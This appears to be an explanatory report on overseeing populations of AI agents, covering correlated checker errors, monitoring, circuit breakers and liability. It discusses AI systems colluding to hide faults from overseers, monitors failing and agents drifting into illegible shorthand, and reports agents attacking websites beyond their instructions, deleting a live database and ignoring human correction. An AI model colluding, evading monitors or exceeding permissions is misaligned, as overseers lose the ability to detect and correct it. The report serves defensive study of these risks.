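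If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so the best applicant goes unhired whenever the algorithm ranks them last, which happens 15% of the time. If both use recruiters, the best applicant goes unhired only when two people make separate mistakes. The first recruiter has a 40% chance of preferring someone else, and the second then has a 30% chance of preferring the other remaining applicant, so both mistakes happen 12% of the time. The firms therefore miss the best applicant less often with recruiters, even though the recruiters are less accurate than the algorithm.

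Each firm will adopt the algorithm anyway. When each firm uses its own recruiter, each has a 44% chance of getting the best applicant. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 50.5% and its rival's falls to 40.5%. The rival then switches too, and both end up with 42.5%, less than the 44% they started with.

In hiring, the loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on it in a related model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. When Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs, the firms did worst if they all used one randomly chosen model, but they did best if each used a different company's latest model, because accuracy made up for the similarity. Applicants who got jobs were actually happier with them under a monoculture, since the same people received most of the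 offers and could choose among them. The people at the bottom of every list fared worse. When 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter and picked their models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen interviewees by lottery. (Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs.)

These results are less reassuring for checking than for hiring. A firm still benefits from a good hiring algorithm when its rival uses the same one. But a second checker helps only when it catches something the first one missed, so it is less useful the more similar it is to the first.

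The supply of AI models is concentrated, and even models from separate companies are alike. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models from 20 providers and found little diversity among them. They suspect that developers have converged on similar training data and methods, and that some train their models on other models' output.

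Monoculture is also hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that a shared error looks just like successful confirmation, because every agent reaches the same conclusion. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) gives an example from mathematics tutoring. Three models sorted students' difficulties into categories and agreed closely with one another, scoring 0.76 to 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the human consensus was only 0.52 to 0.60. A manager who saw only how well the models agreed with one another would think the sorting was reliable. Gradient Institute advises treating unanimity on a new or ambiguous question as a possible warning.

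### Would capable systems protect one another?

A checker might also detect a fault and not report it. Several highly capable AI systems could have quite different goals, yet each might achieve more of its own by cooperating with the others than by exposing them to people. If they could predict one another's reasoning well enough, they might not even need to communicate to cooperate. They would then all report to their overseers that everything was fine.

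Drexler accepts that AI systems could collude but denies that this is inevitable. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history, communicate freely and interact repeatedly. It is much harder among many different systems when each sees only part of the situation, communicates through narrow channels and makes a single decision with no memory of earlier ones. It is harder still if one honest report can expose the rest. Designers can choose the conditions that hinder collusion, and often have ordinary reasons to do so. For instance, varied critics catch more errors, and a fixed model with no memory gives more consistent results.

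This argument also depends on independence. Suppose each of 20 critics has a 90% chance of keeping quiet about a deception. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 90%, the same as with a single critic.

Incidents so far are consistent with Drexler's list of conditions. The pricing agents that matched one another to the penny could watch each other's moves round after round. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could exchange messages once they had found one another, and Tieman and Markou note that refusals among those involved were rare. Neither case involved a careful attempt to set different systems against each other, so neither refutes Drexler, whose argument requires only that some workable arrangement exist. But they suggest that a company shouldn't expect its agents to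 report one another by default.

Nobody knows whether such an arrangement would work with systems far more capable than people. Measurements of shared errors don't settle the question, since two models could make different mistakes in arithmetic and still both decide not to report a problem. The objection that systems might collude is strongest when just two powerful systems check each other, because only two parties have to agree. It is weaker for a large and varied group whose members don't know who else is checking.

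### What raises independence, and what it costs

Asking the same model again is the easiest extra check, but usually the least informative. Ding (2026) examined 265,000 answers in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* and found that a model's agreement with itself was only a weak sign that it was right. This sign was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was more confident without being more accurate.

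Giving the checkers different instructions may not help much either. When Kohli reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the options, the effective number of judges hardly changed, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it slightly. The same problem could affect Evans and colleagues' auditors, which are supposed to have different values from the systems they audit. If a labour department's auditor and a company's hiring tool run on the same model, different values might make the auditor more willing to object, but it could still miss the same things as the tool.

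Using a different model is better, though the gain can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two checkers. If they accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, then 9.8% of false claims get past both (4% + 0.36 × 16%). Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Halving each checker's error rate at the original ρ lowers it to 4.2%.

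Their measurements of 15 open models show the same thing. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families rather than the same family cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, shared acceptance rose slightly. So a company with one good checker and one bad one will often gain more by improving the bad checker than by looking for an unusual one. But more accurate models also tend to make more similar mistakes, which may reduce the gain.

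A checker that is less similar to the other but also less accurate can easily be a poor choice. Suppose one of the two checkers in the example were replaced with one that accepts 40% of false claims, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the other's. That would leave the share of false claims that both accept at about 10%.

Choosing models by how they behave works better than choosing them by brand. Tieman and Markou measured how differently models compose their answers to everyday prompts, then used those differences to pick diverse groups of five. Under majority voting, these groups gave slightly more right answers than equally capable groups picked at random, and fewer wrong ones (11.4 per 100 questions, compared with 12.7). Requiring four of the five to agree mostly made the diverse groups answer less often, and the answers they did give were no more reliable.

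Independent checkers also raise more false alarms. If five of them each object to 5% of sound work, and any one objection stops the work, they will stop about 23% of it, compared with 5% for five identical checkers. A company under pressure to move quickly will be tempted to ignore lone objections, even though the reason to use independent checkers is that one may catch a problem the others miss.

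Even different models lose their independence if they read each other's answers before giving their own. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that peers' wrong answers misled models more effectively than right answers corrected them. Checkers should therefore give their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, although this means they can't pool what they know until afterwards. The debt covenants case suggests that each checker should also fetch its own copy of the source, because four models that all read the same incomplete extract can't find what it leaves out.

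Testers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, both must be wrong about one of them. But the test misses the error if both confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one. A company can also plant known faults and count how many get past every checker. If none of 300 does, probably fewer than 1% of faults of that kind would, though the result doesn't cover kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

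The most dependable way to avoid sharing a language model's blind spots is to check its work with something other than a language model. Gradient Institute recommends human review and rule-based checks alongside AI judges. To test a hiring algorithm for bias, a labour department could begin with a simple program that counts how many applicants from each group got interviews. The count wouldn't explain a gap or show whether each decision was fair. For that, the department would need people to read the files, and since they could read only a small fraction, it would have to choose which ones.

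## How can a whole population of AI systems be monitored?

Suppose 10,000 AI agents each take one action every ten seconds, such as sending a message, opening a file or making a payment. Together they take 86.4 million actions a day, and almost 50 million pairs of agents could affect each other. A person who spends about a minute on each action can review 500 in a working day, so reviewing even one action in a thousand would take about 173 people.

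A sample of that size works well for finding common faults but poorly for finding an interaction failure that involves a few agents for a few minutes. If one action in a thousand went wrong in the same way, each day's sample would include about 86 examples. But if a harmful event consists of 100 actions, the chance that the sample includes any of them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. A reader would probably need to see at least two of them to notice a connection, and the chance that the sample includes two or more is below 0.5%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the company would have to read about 3% of all actions, which would take about 5,100 people.

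The ten-second pace is an assumption. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents sent far fewer messages, about 740,000 a day, but reading them all would still have taken almost 1,500 people, and messages are only part of what agents do. AI checkers could read much more, but they share blind spots, and like people, they can miss patterns when they look at actions one at a time.

The alternative is to measure the whole system. Suppose each of the 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of switching its owner's electricity supplier in a given week. If they decide independently, about 100 will switch, give or take 10 or 20. If 200 switch, something is almost certainly making them act together, even though each record looks normal. Monitors can detect this by counting the switches, without reading any messages. But they can't tell from the count whether the cause was a harmful feedback loop or a supplier that cut its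 prices.

### Three tiers of control

Who can take such measurements depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | What people can see | What people can stop |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | The owner can log every action, message and file change | The owner can stop any agent, along with the sub-agents it created |
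| Shared framework, such as a marketplace | Each member sees its own agents, and the operator can see patterns across members if the rules make them share data | Each member can stop its own agents, and the operator can slow or suspend anyone's |
| Open environment | Each owner sees its own agents and whatever others choose to reveal | Each owner can stop its own agents or refuse to deal with others, but nobody can halt the rest |

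When one company owns all the agents, the main limit on monitoring is people's attention. Reid and colleagues suggest that the company set a maximum workload for each reviewer and slow the agents down when the queue exceeds it. The company can also test its reviewers with planted errors, just as it can test AI checkers. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person nominally "in the loop" also needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A reviewer who sees only the final output lacks that information, and the logs that would provide it may belong to another company.

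In a marketplace, a member could inspect all its own agents and still not know that they were taking part in a price spiral. Only the operator can see that. Timing also matters more, because a member can't undo an exchange on its own once another company has shipped goods or received confidential data. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final.

A company can also be wrong about which tier it is in, for example if customers start sending agents to a service it built for people.

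### Four layers of protection

*Distributional AGI Safety*, the paper that proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, also contains a detailed plan for protecting a market of agents. Tomašev and colleagues divide the plan into four layers:

- Market design sets the rules on identity, payments, permissions and automatic halts.
- Baseline agent safety covers what each agent must demonstrate before it enters, including that an authorised person can stop it.
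- Monitoring and oversight look for problems that the rules didn't anticipate.
- Regulation adds liability, standards, insurance and international coordination from outside the market.

They don't expect any single layer to be enough, and they note that the combination is robust only if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. That may be hard to achieve, because several layers rely on the same records. If the directory linking agents to owners is wrong, the market may admit agents it should have barred, the monitors will misread who is dealing with whom, and an insurer may charge the wrong company. The directory and the logs therefore need stronger protection than any tool that uses them.

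### Open and closed markets

How far a problem among agents can spread depends partly on how open their market is. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call a market permeable if events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa. They also distinguish markets that someone designed from those that emerge as firms adopt agents. If current trends continue, they expect a large, permeable market that nobody designed, in which something like the 2010 flash crash could spread to the human economy.

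A partly closed market is more practical than a completely sealed one, whose agents couldn't obtain anything their owners wanted. Agents in a partly closed market might reach the outside world only through a few gateways that the operator watches. They might also trade in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money under supervision. If prices inside the market collapsed, the operator could restrict currency exchange while it investigated.

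No firm can arrange this alone, because permeability depends on what everyone does. A firm that sends its agents through a slow, supervised gateway may lose business to one that lets its agents pay suppliers directly. The ten firms had the same problem with their safety checks.

*Distributional AI Safety* also proposes several financial safeguards for such a market, including a bond that an agent must deposit before it takes on high-stakes work. The agent loses the bond if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. If misconduct would earn the agent's owner $1,000 and the overseer catches one case in five, the bond has to be more than $5,000 to deter the owner, because the expected loss on a $5,000 bond is 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000. Bonds work best where monitoring is already good, since a lower detection rate requires a larger bond. If the overseer catches only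 one case in 50, the bond has to exceed $50,000, which could keep small firms out of the market.

Another safeguard is a tiny fee on each interaction. If the fee were a hundredth of a cent, an agent that acted every ten seconds would pay 86 cents a day. One that retried 30 times a second, as some of Anthropic's agents did at the shared job queue, would pay about $259 a day. The fee would discourage pointless repetition without anyone needing to detect it, although agents with urgent, legitimate work would pay it too.

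Tomašev and colleagues also worry that careful agents will cost more and run more slowly, and so lose customers to careless ones. They propose safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. This depends on buyers trusting the certificates and caring about safety, and buyers may not care if the harm falls on someone else.

### Identifiers and logs

The table summarises the main monitoring tools.

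| Tool | Input | Trigger | Response | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A credential that ties the agent to a responsible owner | No valid credential, or an action outside the agent's permissions | Refuse the action and contact the owner | An honest agent's credential expires in the middle of a job |
| Log | Records of actions, messages and file changes | A gap in the record, or a claim with no source | Trace the chain back and correct it | A crash has destroyed some entries |
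| Systemic indicator | Prices, transactions and resource use across all agents | Many agents change their behaviour at once | Investigate, and slow activity if necessary | The agents are all reacting sensibly to real news |
| Graph analysis | Who messages, pays or shares files with whom | A tight cluster forms and its abilities or resources jump | Test the cluster and limit its resources | The cluster is an ordinary project team |
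| Circuit breaker | Live readings from the indicators | A reading crosses a threshold | Slow activity, then pause it | A holiday sale doubles the number of transactions |

Identifiers come first because the other tools work only if it is clear which agent did what. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines identity binding as verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. The identity doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action.

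The link has to cover individual instances, since two copies of one model can have different users and behave differently. It also has to show when many agents belong to one owner. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or roughly 88 per person. On such a network, a thousand favourable reviews might represent a thousand independent opinions or only about a dozen.

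Agents could also carry credentials that attest to their record. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) gives the example of a marketplace that signs a statement about a seller's agent's past sales. The agent stores the statement and shows it to a buyer's agent, which checks the signature. The buyer still has to trust the marketplace. Cancelling a credential is harder than issuing one, because no central office is in touch with everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which doesn't suit an agent that runs for months.

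An identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it. Chan and colleagues point out that some other tools help immediately, even if hardly anyone else adopts them, such as controls that let a user step in while an agent is working and ways to reverse what the agent has done. A company with a small budget might sensibly start with these tools.

Logging where shared files come from can help monitors catch errors that spread between agents. One such error occurred in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. A Claude agent looking for the list created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. According to Reid and colleagues, four agents searched for the list for four days, although people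 repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Someone reading the agents' actions one at a time would have seen an agent create an empty file, which is harmless, but a log of each file's origin would have shown that this one didn't come from a real list.

When agents belong to different companies, each company can keep its own log and sign its entries. A signature commits the company to its version of events, so it can't quietly change the story later, but it doesn't prove that the version is true. (Even complete logs may not settle who is at fault, which is a matter for the law on liability.)

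### Indicators and graphs

The count of electricity customers is one systemic indicator, a measure that can show when agents are acting in step. A marketplace could use other indicators, such as whether sellers' prices rise together when their costs haven't changed, what share of its computing power each group of agents uses, or how many agents rely on one supplier.

Tomašev and colleagues want the exact triggers to be secret and to change over time, because agents may adapt to any fixed target. Financial auditors keep some of their tests secret for the same reason. But if the operator wrongly suspends a business's agents, the business will find it hard to appeal against a rule it can't see.

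A monitor can use graph analysis to map which agents are in contact with each other. Suppose each of 10,000 agents regularly contacts 20 others. A random group of 50 agents would have two or three links among them, out of a possible 1,225. If a monitor finds 50 agents with 400 links among them, they are clearly working together. Tomašev and colleagues hope to detect a patchwork AGI this way, especially if the cluster is also gaining resources.

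Finding a cluster is easier than telling whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's groups of mathematics agents would have looked like this kind of cluster, and so might a company's payroll agents at the end of the month. To tell whether a cluster has a dangerous ability, someone would have to test it as a group. The graph also keeps changing because owners delete, copy and restart agents all the time, which is another reason to have identifiers that last.

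The method works best when the owner knows what the graph should look like. The 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident should have had no links, because OpenAI meant them to work separately. A single message between two of them would have justified an alarm, provided the monitor covered the channel they used.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or halts activity when a measured risk crosses a threshold. Making it automatic lets it act faster than a person could. Suppose a harmful instruction spreads among the 10,000 agents, and the number affected doubles every ten seconds. It will reach all of them in a little over two minutes, before most people could work out what was happening. A breaker that trips at 100 affected agents will act after just over one minute. If it makes every agent ten times slower, the instruction will take another 11 minutes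 to reach the rest, which might be long enough for a person to step in.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a market of AI agents respond in stages to warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of resources. The market would first raise the cost of transactions or limit how often particular agents can act. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had identified the cause and, if necessary, contained it.

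Starting with a mild response makes sense because most alarms will be false. If a monitor checks 1,000 parts of a market every minute, it makes 1.44 million checks a day. A false alarm in just one of every 100,000 checks would mean about 14 a day. If a real cascade happens once a month, even a breaker that catches every cascade will raise more than 400 false alarms for each real one. An operator that paused the whole market at every alarm would soon lose its customers or switch the breaker off. Slowing one part of the market for a few minutes is much less disruptive.

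Stopping agents is also more complicated than stopping share trading. An agent may have handed work to others, so the order to stop has to reach all of them, and some may be halfway through a payment. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to be able to resume safely if the interruption proves unnecessary.

### What was in use in 2026

Most of the tools companies can use on their own agents already exist. Companies can give each agent its own credentials through ordinary identity and access systems, and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires them to log chains of actions. They can also cap an agent's spending or the number of sub-agents it creates.

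Some of the clearest progress in monitoring agents across companies is in payments. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for certain cards from two banks. It lets the shop, the shop's bank and the customer's bank recognise that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems at about the same time.

Registries exist too, but none has general authority. Agents can list themselves on sites such as a2aregistry.org, and MIT's Project NANDA is building a federated registry that would also record agents' reputations. Secure websites depend on certificates, and a free service called Let's Encrypt made these nearly universal. In August 2026 agents had no equivalent that was widely trusted. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that no technical standard covers the whole life of a delegation, which runs from a person giving an agent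 authority to that authority ending. (Developers would have to agree on such a standard.)

Stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers to halt trading, and an agent marketplace could adopt them. A halt across several platforms is only a proposal. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the operators together, and that an operator who triggered one might have no legal protection against claims for the interruption. Using graph analysis to detect emerging abilities is also a proposal, and nobody is in a position to do this in open environments.

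The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are open to anyone, but they mostly record harms that have already become public, including dramatic cases such as a coding agent that deleted a company's live database. They are likely to miss the small failures that companies find and fix internally, which would be more useful for setting an alarm's threshold.

Singapore's media regulator and a group of security agencies from the Five Eyes countries published guidance on agents in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured part of the ecosystem. It examined servers that provide tools for agents and found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. The study measured tools rather than behaviour, but it shows that a public body can track a population without controlling it.

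### Illegible messages, privacy and power

Agents may stop communicating in language that people can read. Reid and colleagues expect that agents could drift towards a shorthand because it is more efficient, and in an open environment nobody would be responsible for preventing this. An owner can require its agents to attach a readable summary to each handover, stating who asked for what and why, though the summary may not match the agent's real reasoning. Counts and graphs would still work, because they don't depend on what the messages mean. Unreadable messages would therefore hinder investigating alarms more than raising them.

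Logs also create a privacy problem. Jenkins and colleagues, who base their report on a March 2026 workshop of 30 experts, give the example of a medical agent. It could make a fatal mistake, so people need to be able to audit it, but the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. Jenkins and colleagues recommend keeping routine data and evidence of incidents under different rules, and giving each party only the access it needs to answer the questions it is entitled to ask. A court might see one patient's full record, while a regulator sees only how often the agent overrode a doctor.

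Companies can also share warning signs without sharing the underlying data. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks got better at detecting fraud by pooling patterns rather than customers' records. Some privacy risk remains, because a record of which agents contact each other can be revealing even without the messages. For example, if someone's agent keeps contacting divorce lawyers' agents, that person may be considering a divorce.

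Whoever runs the monitor gains power over everyone in the market. A marketplace that sells its own products could use its monitoring data to undercut other sellers, and a government could suspend its critics' agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might capture the infrastructure and disable it or use it as a weapon. They want several independent bodies with the authority to investigate and intervene. For example, one body could hold the agents' identity records while another tracked the indicators. Dividing control slows the response to an emergency, but the market could slow down automatically and require a second body's approval for a full pause.

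### Should large swarms be illegal?

Some people would rather limit the agents than build all these monitoring systems. In September 2026, *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) reported that agents were acting outside their instructions more often. Two days later, the management scholar Tom Davenport called for a ban on large swarms. He argues in *It’s the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) that agents need a human in the loop, and that this is possible only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He cites the attack on Hugging Face, as well as OpenAI agents' intrusions into the code-sharing site RubyGems, a German programming site and several Australian government websites.

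The number of possible interactions is a good argument for limiting the number of agents. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs, but nine form only 36, and one person could plausibly learn how all nine affect one another. A limit is also easy to understand and doesn't depend on monitoring tools that may not work.

But even with a low limit, people couldn't read every action. Nine agents that each act every ten seconds take 77,760 actions a day, enough to occupy about 156 readers. And if the limit applied to each owner, 1,000 firms with nine agents each could still form a market of 9,000 agents and about 40 million pairs. In Bariach and Law's fishing-boat parable, for example, the harm would be just as bad if each of the 100 captains owned a single boat.

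A ban would also have prevented the Navier–Stokes result, or at least that way of reaching it. And it would be hard to enforce, because one agent can do the work of several and, as Arbel and colleagues showed, there is no agreed way to count agents.

Davenport's underlying point is that a fleet shouldn't outgrow the people who oversee it, and a regulator could act on that without setting a fixed number. It could make the fleet's permitted size and speed depend on how well its owner monitors it, tested with the planted errors that Reid and colleagues recommend. A company whose reviewers and software caught 95 of 100 planted errors could then run more agents than one that caught 60. The regulator would have to choose the errors itself and keep them secret, and it should include some that can be found only by reading several agents' records together.

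## Who is answerable when harm comes from an interaction?

Suppose a public swimming pool uses an AI agent to buy chlorine tablets through an online marketplace. The pool's manager has told it to order again if it gets no confirmation within an hour. The marketplace's agent saves on transport by combining orders for the same address, so it waits two hours after each order in case another follows. The supplier's agent ships whatever the marketplace confirms, and it may tell drivers to leave sealed tubs in a customer's yard if the storeroom is full.

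One morning the pool's agent orders a pallet of tablets. An hour passes without a confirmation, so it orders another, which restarts the marketplace's two-hour wait. This repeats until the evening deadline, when the marketplace's agent confirms ten pallets. The driver stacks most of them in the yard, the tubs at the bottom crack, and rain gets in. Chlorine gas drifts into the bakery next door and ruins ovens and stock worth $100,000.

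Each agent stayed within its mandate, the range of actions its principal allowed. The bakery had never dealt with any of the three firms. Its owner will want to know who caused the loss, who authorised it and who will pay, and these questions can have different answers.

### Cause and authority

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the loss would still have happened if a party had acted differently. The bakery would have avoided its loss if any one of the repeat orders, the marketplace's wait or the rule about the yard had been absent. All three firms therefore caused the loss, and the test doesn't rank them by responsibility.

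With more contributors, the test may pick out nobody. Suppose ten pools each keep a tonne of tablets in a shared depot, where a fire becomes uncontrollable if more than six tonnes are stored. Without any one pool's tonne, the remaining nine would still exceed that limit, so no single pool made the difference.

Authority is just as hard to establish. The pool's manager authorised every order by setting the rule, but nobody authorised the resulting stack of pallets in a yard. This may not matter between the firms, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The pool may well owe the supplier for all ten pallets, but the firms' contracts with one another give the bakery nothing.

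*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes how tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) should treat agents. It rejects the excuse that an AI acted autonomously, and would have courts examine how a person and an agent worked together to find the point where events departed from what the person had authorised. This would work well if the pool's agent had bought from an unlicensed seller, but in the chlorine case a court could read all three firms' records without finding such a point.

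### Many hands and responsibility gaps

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of identifying who is responsible for a decision that many officials helped make. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, see the same problem with AI agents, because no participant has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. The marketplace's engineers knew about the two-hour wait, the pool's manager knew how little the store could hold, and the company that trained the pool's model may have known that it tends to keep trying, but nobody knew all three facts.

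Responsibility can be hard to assign even when all the agents have a single owner. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials and concluded that agents that work across departments make it harder to assign responsibility. But those departments share a boss who can decide who is responsible for what.

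A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for someone to answer for it but nobody meets the conditions for blame. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which several people may each deserve a little blame. In an interview in *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List asks whether harm from AI might be like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame.

The chlorine accident could be a case of carelessness or a gap in responsibility, depending on what the managers should have foreseen. Anthropic's agents at the shared job queue had already shown how persistently an agent can retry. A manager who knew about them and still set no limit on repeat orders was arguably careless. If nobody could have predicted the loop, there is a gap, and even good logs of which agent did what would not put anyone at fault.

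### Could the group itself be responsible?

Companies sometimes cause harm without any employee deserving blame, and the company then has to pay. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that this can be more than a convenient fiction. A collective is an agent in its own right if it meets three conditions:

- it has a representation of its environment
- it has goals
- it can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals

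A well-run company meets all three. A crowd moving through a square doesn't, even if it forms patterns that nobody planned.

A collective needs organisation to meet these conditions, because adding up its members' opinions can produce a contradiction. Suppose three agents vote on whether to refuse a delivery, and the rule is to refuse if the store is full and rain is likely.

| | Is the store full? | Is rain likely? | Refuse the delivery? |
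|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the agents think the store is full and most think rain is likely, but most would accept the delivery. The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the facts and then applying the rule, but it will then refuse a delivery that two of its three members would have accepted. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgments can't simply be inferred from its members' judgments.

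They add that a group can be held responsible only if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge its options, and controls which one it takes.

List's 2021 paper *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* compares AI systems with corporations. Both are artificial agents whose effects on the world can be hard to trace to a particular person. List proposed allowing autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can act as moral agents or someone has arranged to take on liability for them. In the 2026 interview, List calls the corporation a template for AI but doesn't claim that everything carries over. Tomašev and colleagues also cite corporate law as evidence that people can solve the problem of liability for groups of agents.

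The three agents in the chlorine case fail List and Pettit's test, and are more like the crowd than the company. Each saw only part of the situation, they had no common goal, and the pile of tubs served nobody's purpose.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes fleet comes much closer. Its agents had one problem to solve, shared findings within their groups and could act on what they learned. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 may be an even better candidate, because they exchanged messages and formed a hierarchy without anyone at the company planning it. It is less clear that either fleet could judge right from wrong as a group.

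Ability alone doesn't make a group answerable. In the interview, List describes a study of multiple-choice exams in which choosing the class's most common answer to each question produced a better score than most students got. The class had no goal of its own, and nobody would hold it responsible for anything.

Both OpenAI fleets already had an owner that a court could hold liable. The idea of a group agent would be most useful when the agents have different owners, but those agents are also the least likely to share a goal and a view of the world. A lasting, self-organised network of agents from many owners, such as a patchwork AGI, might be an exception.

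Even then, someone would need a way to sanction the swarm. A court can take a company's money, but most swarms have none. The court could order the owners to delete the agents, cancel their credentials or restrict what they may do. This might prevent another accident, although an owner could start new copies from the same weights, and it wouldn't replace the bakery's ovens. If the swarm held a deposit, the court could take that, but the money would have come from the owners.

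### Companies run by AI

Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts and be sued in one's own name. Lawmakers can give it to things that aren't agents in List and Pettit's sense, so an AI system wouldn't need to be such an agent to receive it.

Argentina's government proposed something close to this in 2026. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* says the bill, which went to Congress on 29 May, would let a company do business through AI agents without employees, as long as it put "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a type of company that runs on blockchain software. According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), even this most autonomous type would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it forms.

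President Javier Milei argued that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would have a named structure to deal with. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that taking an accountable person out of a company's decisions creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

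Milei is right that a named company is easier to sue than software. But suppose the supplier in the chlorine case were an automated company with $10,000 in the bank. If the bakery won in court, it could collect at most $10,000 from the company, and any shareholders would keep what they had already taken out. An ordinary company can be underfunded too, but it usually has directors who risk prosecution or disqualification. A rule requiring the company to hold enough capital or insurance would matter more to the bakery than the company's legal status.

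Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that a Senate committee had resumed debate on the bill in August. Pessarini (2026) reported in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* that the bill was still in committee in late September. A separate proposal, the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, would establish civil liability for damage caused by AI. Several US states have moved in the opposite direction, toward banning legal status for AI. AI Frontiers published an argument in September 2026 that it is too early for such bans.

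### Four liability rules

If people and companies have to pay, lawmakers can choose among several rules.

To win a negligence claim, the bakery has to prove that a firm owed it a duty of care, was careless, and so caused foreseeable damage. Staying within a mandate is no defence if the mandate was careless. The bakery's lawyers could argue that the pool should have capped repeat orders, that the marketplace should have acknowledged each order at once, and that the supplier should have limited how much its drivers could leave outside. But if a court found all three existing rules reasonable, the bakery would get nothing.

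Strict liability for the deployer, the firm that uses an agent, removes the need to prove carelessness. That closes the responsibility gap, but all three firms here are deployers, so a court still has to divide the damages among them, which can weaken each firm's reason to prevent the accident. Suppose the accident would cause $100,000 in damage and has a 1% chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of $1,000 a year, and the marketplace could prevent it for $600 a year. If the marketplace were liable for only 30% of the damage, prevention would save it just $300 a year, so it might not act. The other two firms could contribute to the cost, if they knew about the risk and neither waited for the other to pay. Under negligence, a court might find the marketplace careless for refusing to spend $600 to avoid a $1,000 expected loss. If it were the only careless firm, it would owe the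 whole $100,000.

Developer liability would make the company that trained the model pay for the harm. This makes sense when the harm comes from a tendency the developer could train out of every copy, such as endless retrying. It makes less sense when the harm comes from how three firms' rules interact, because the developer may never have seen those rules.

Joint and several liability lets the bakery collect the whole sum from any liable firm, which can then claim contributions from the others. It can be combined with negligence or strict liability. If a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the supplier, 30% to the marketplace and 20% to the pool, and the supplier is insolvent, the bakery can still claim the whole sum from the marketplace or the pool.

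| Rule | Bakery receives | Marketplace bears | Pool bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm owes only its own share | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
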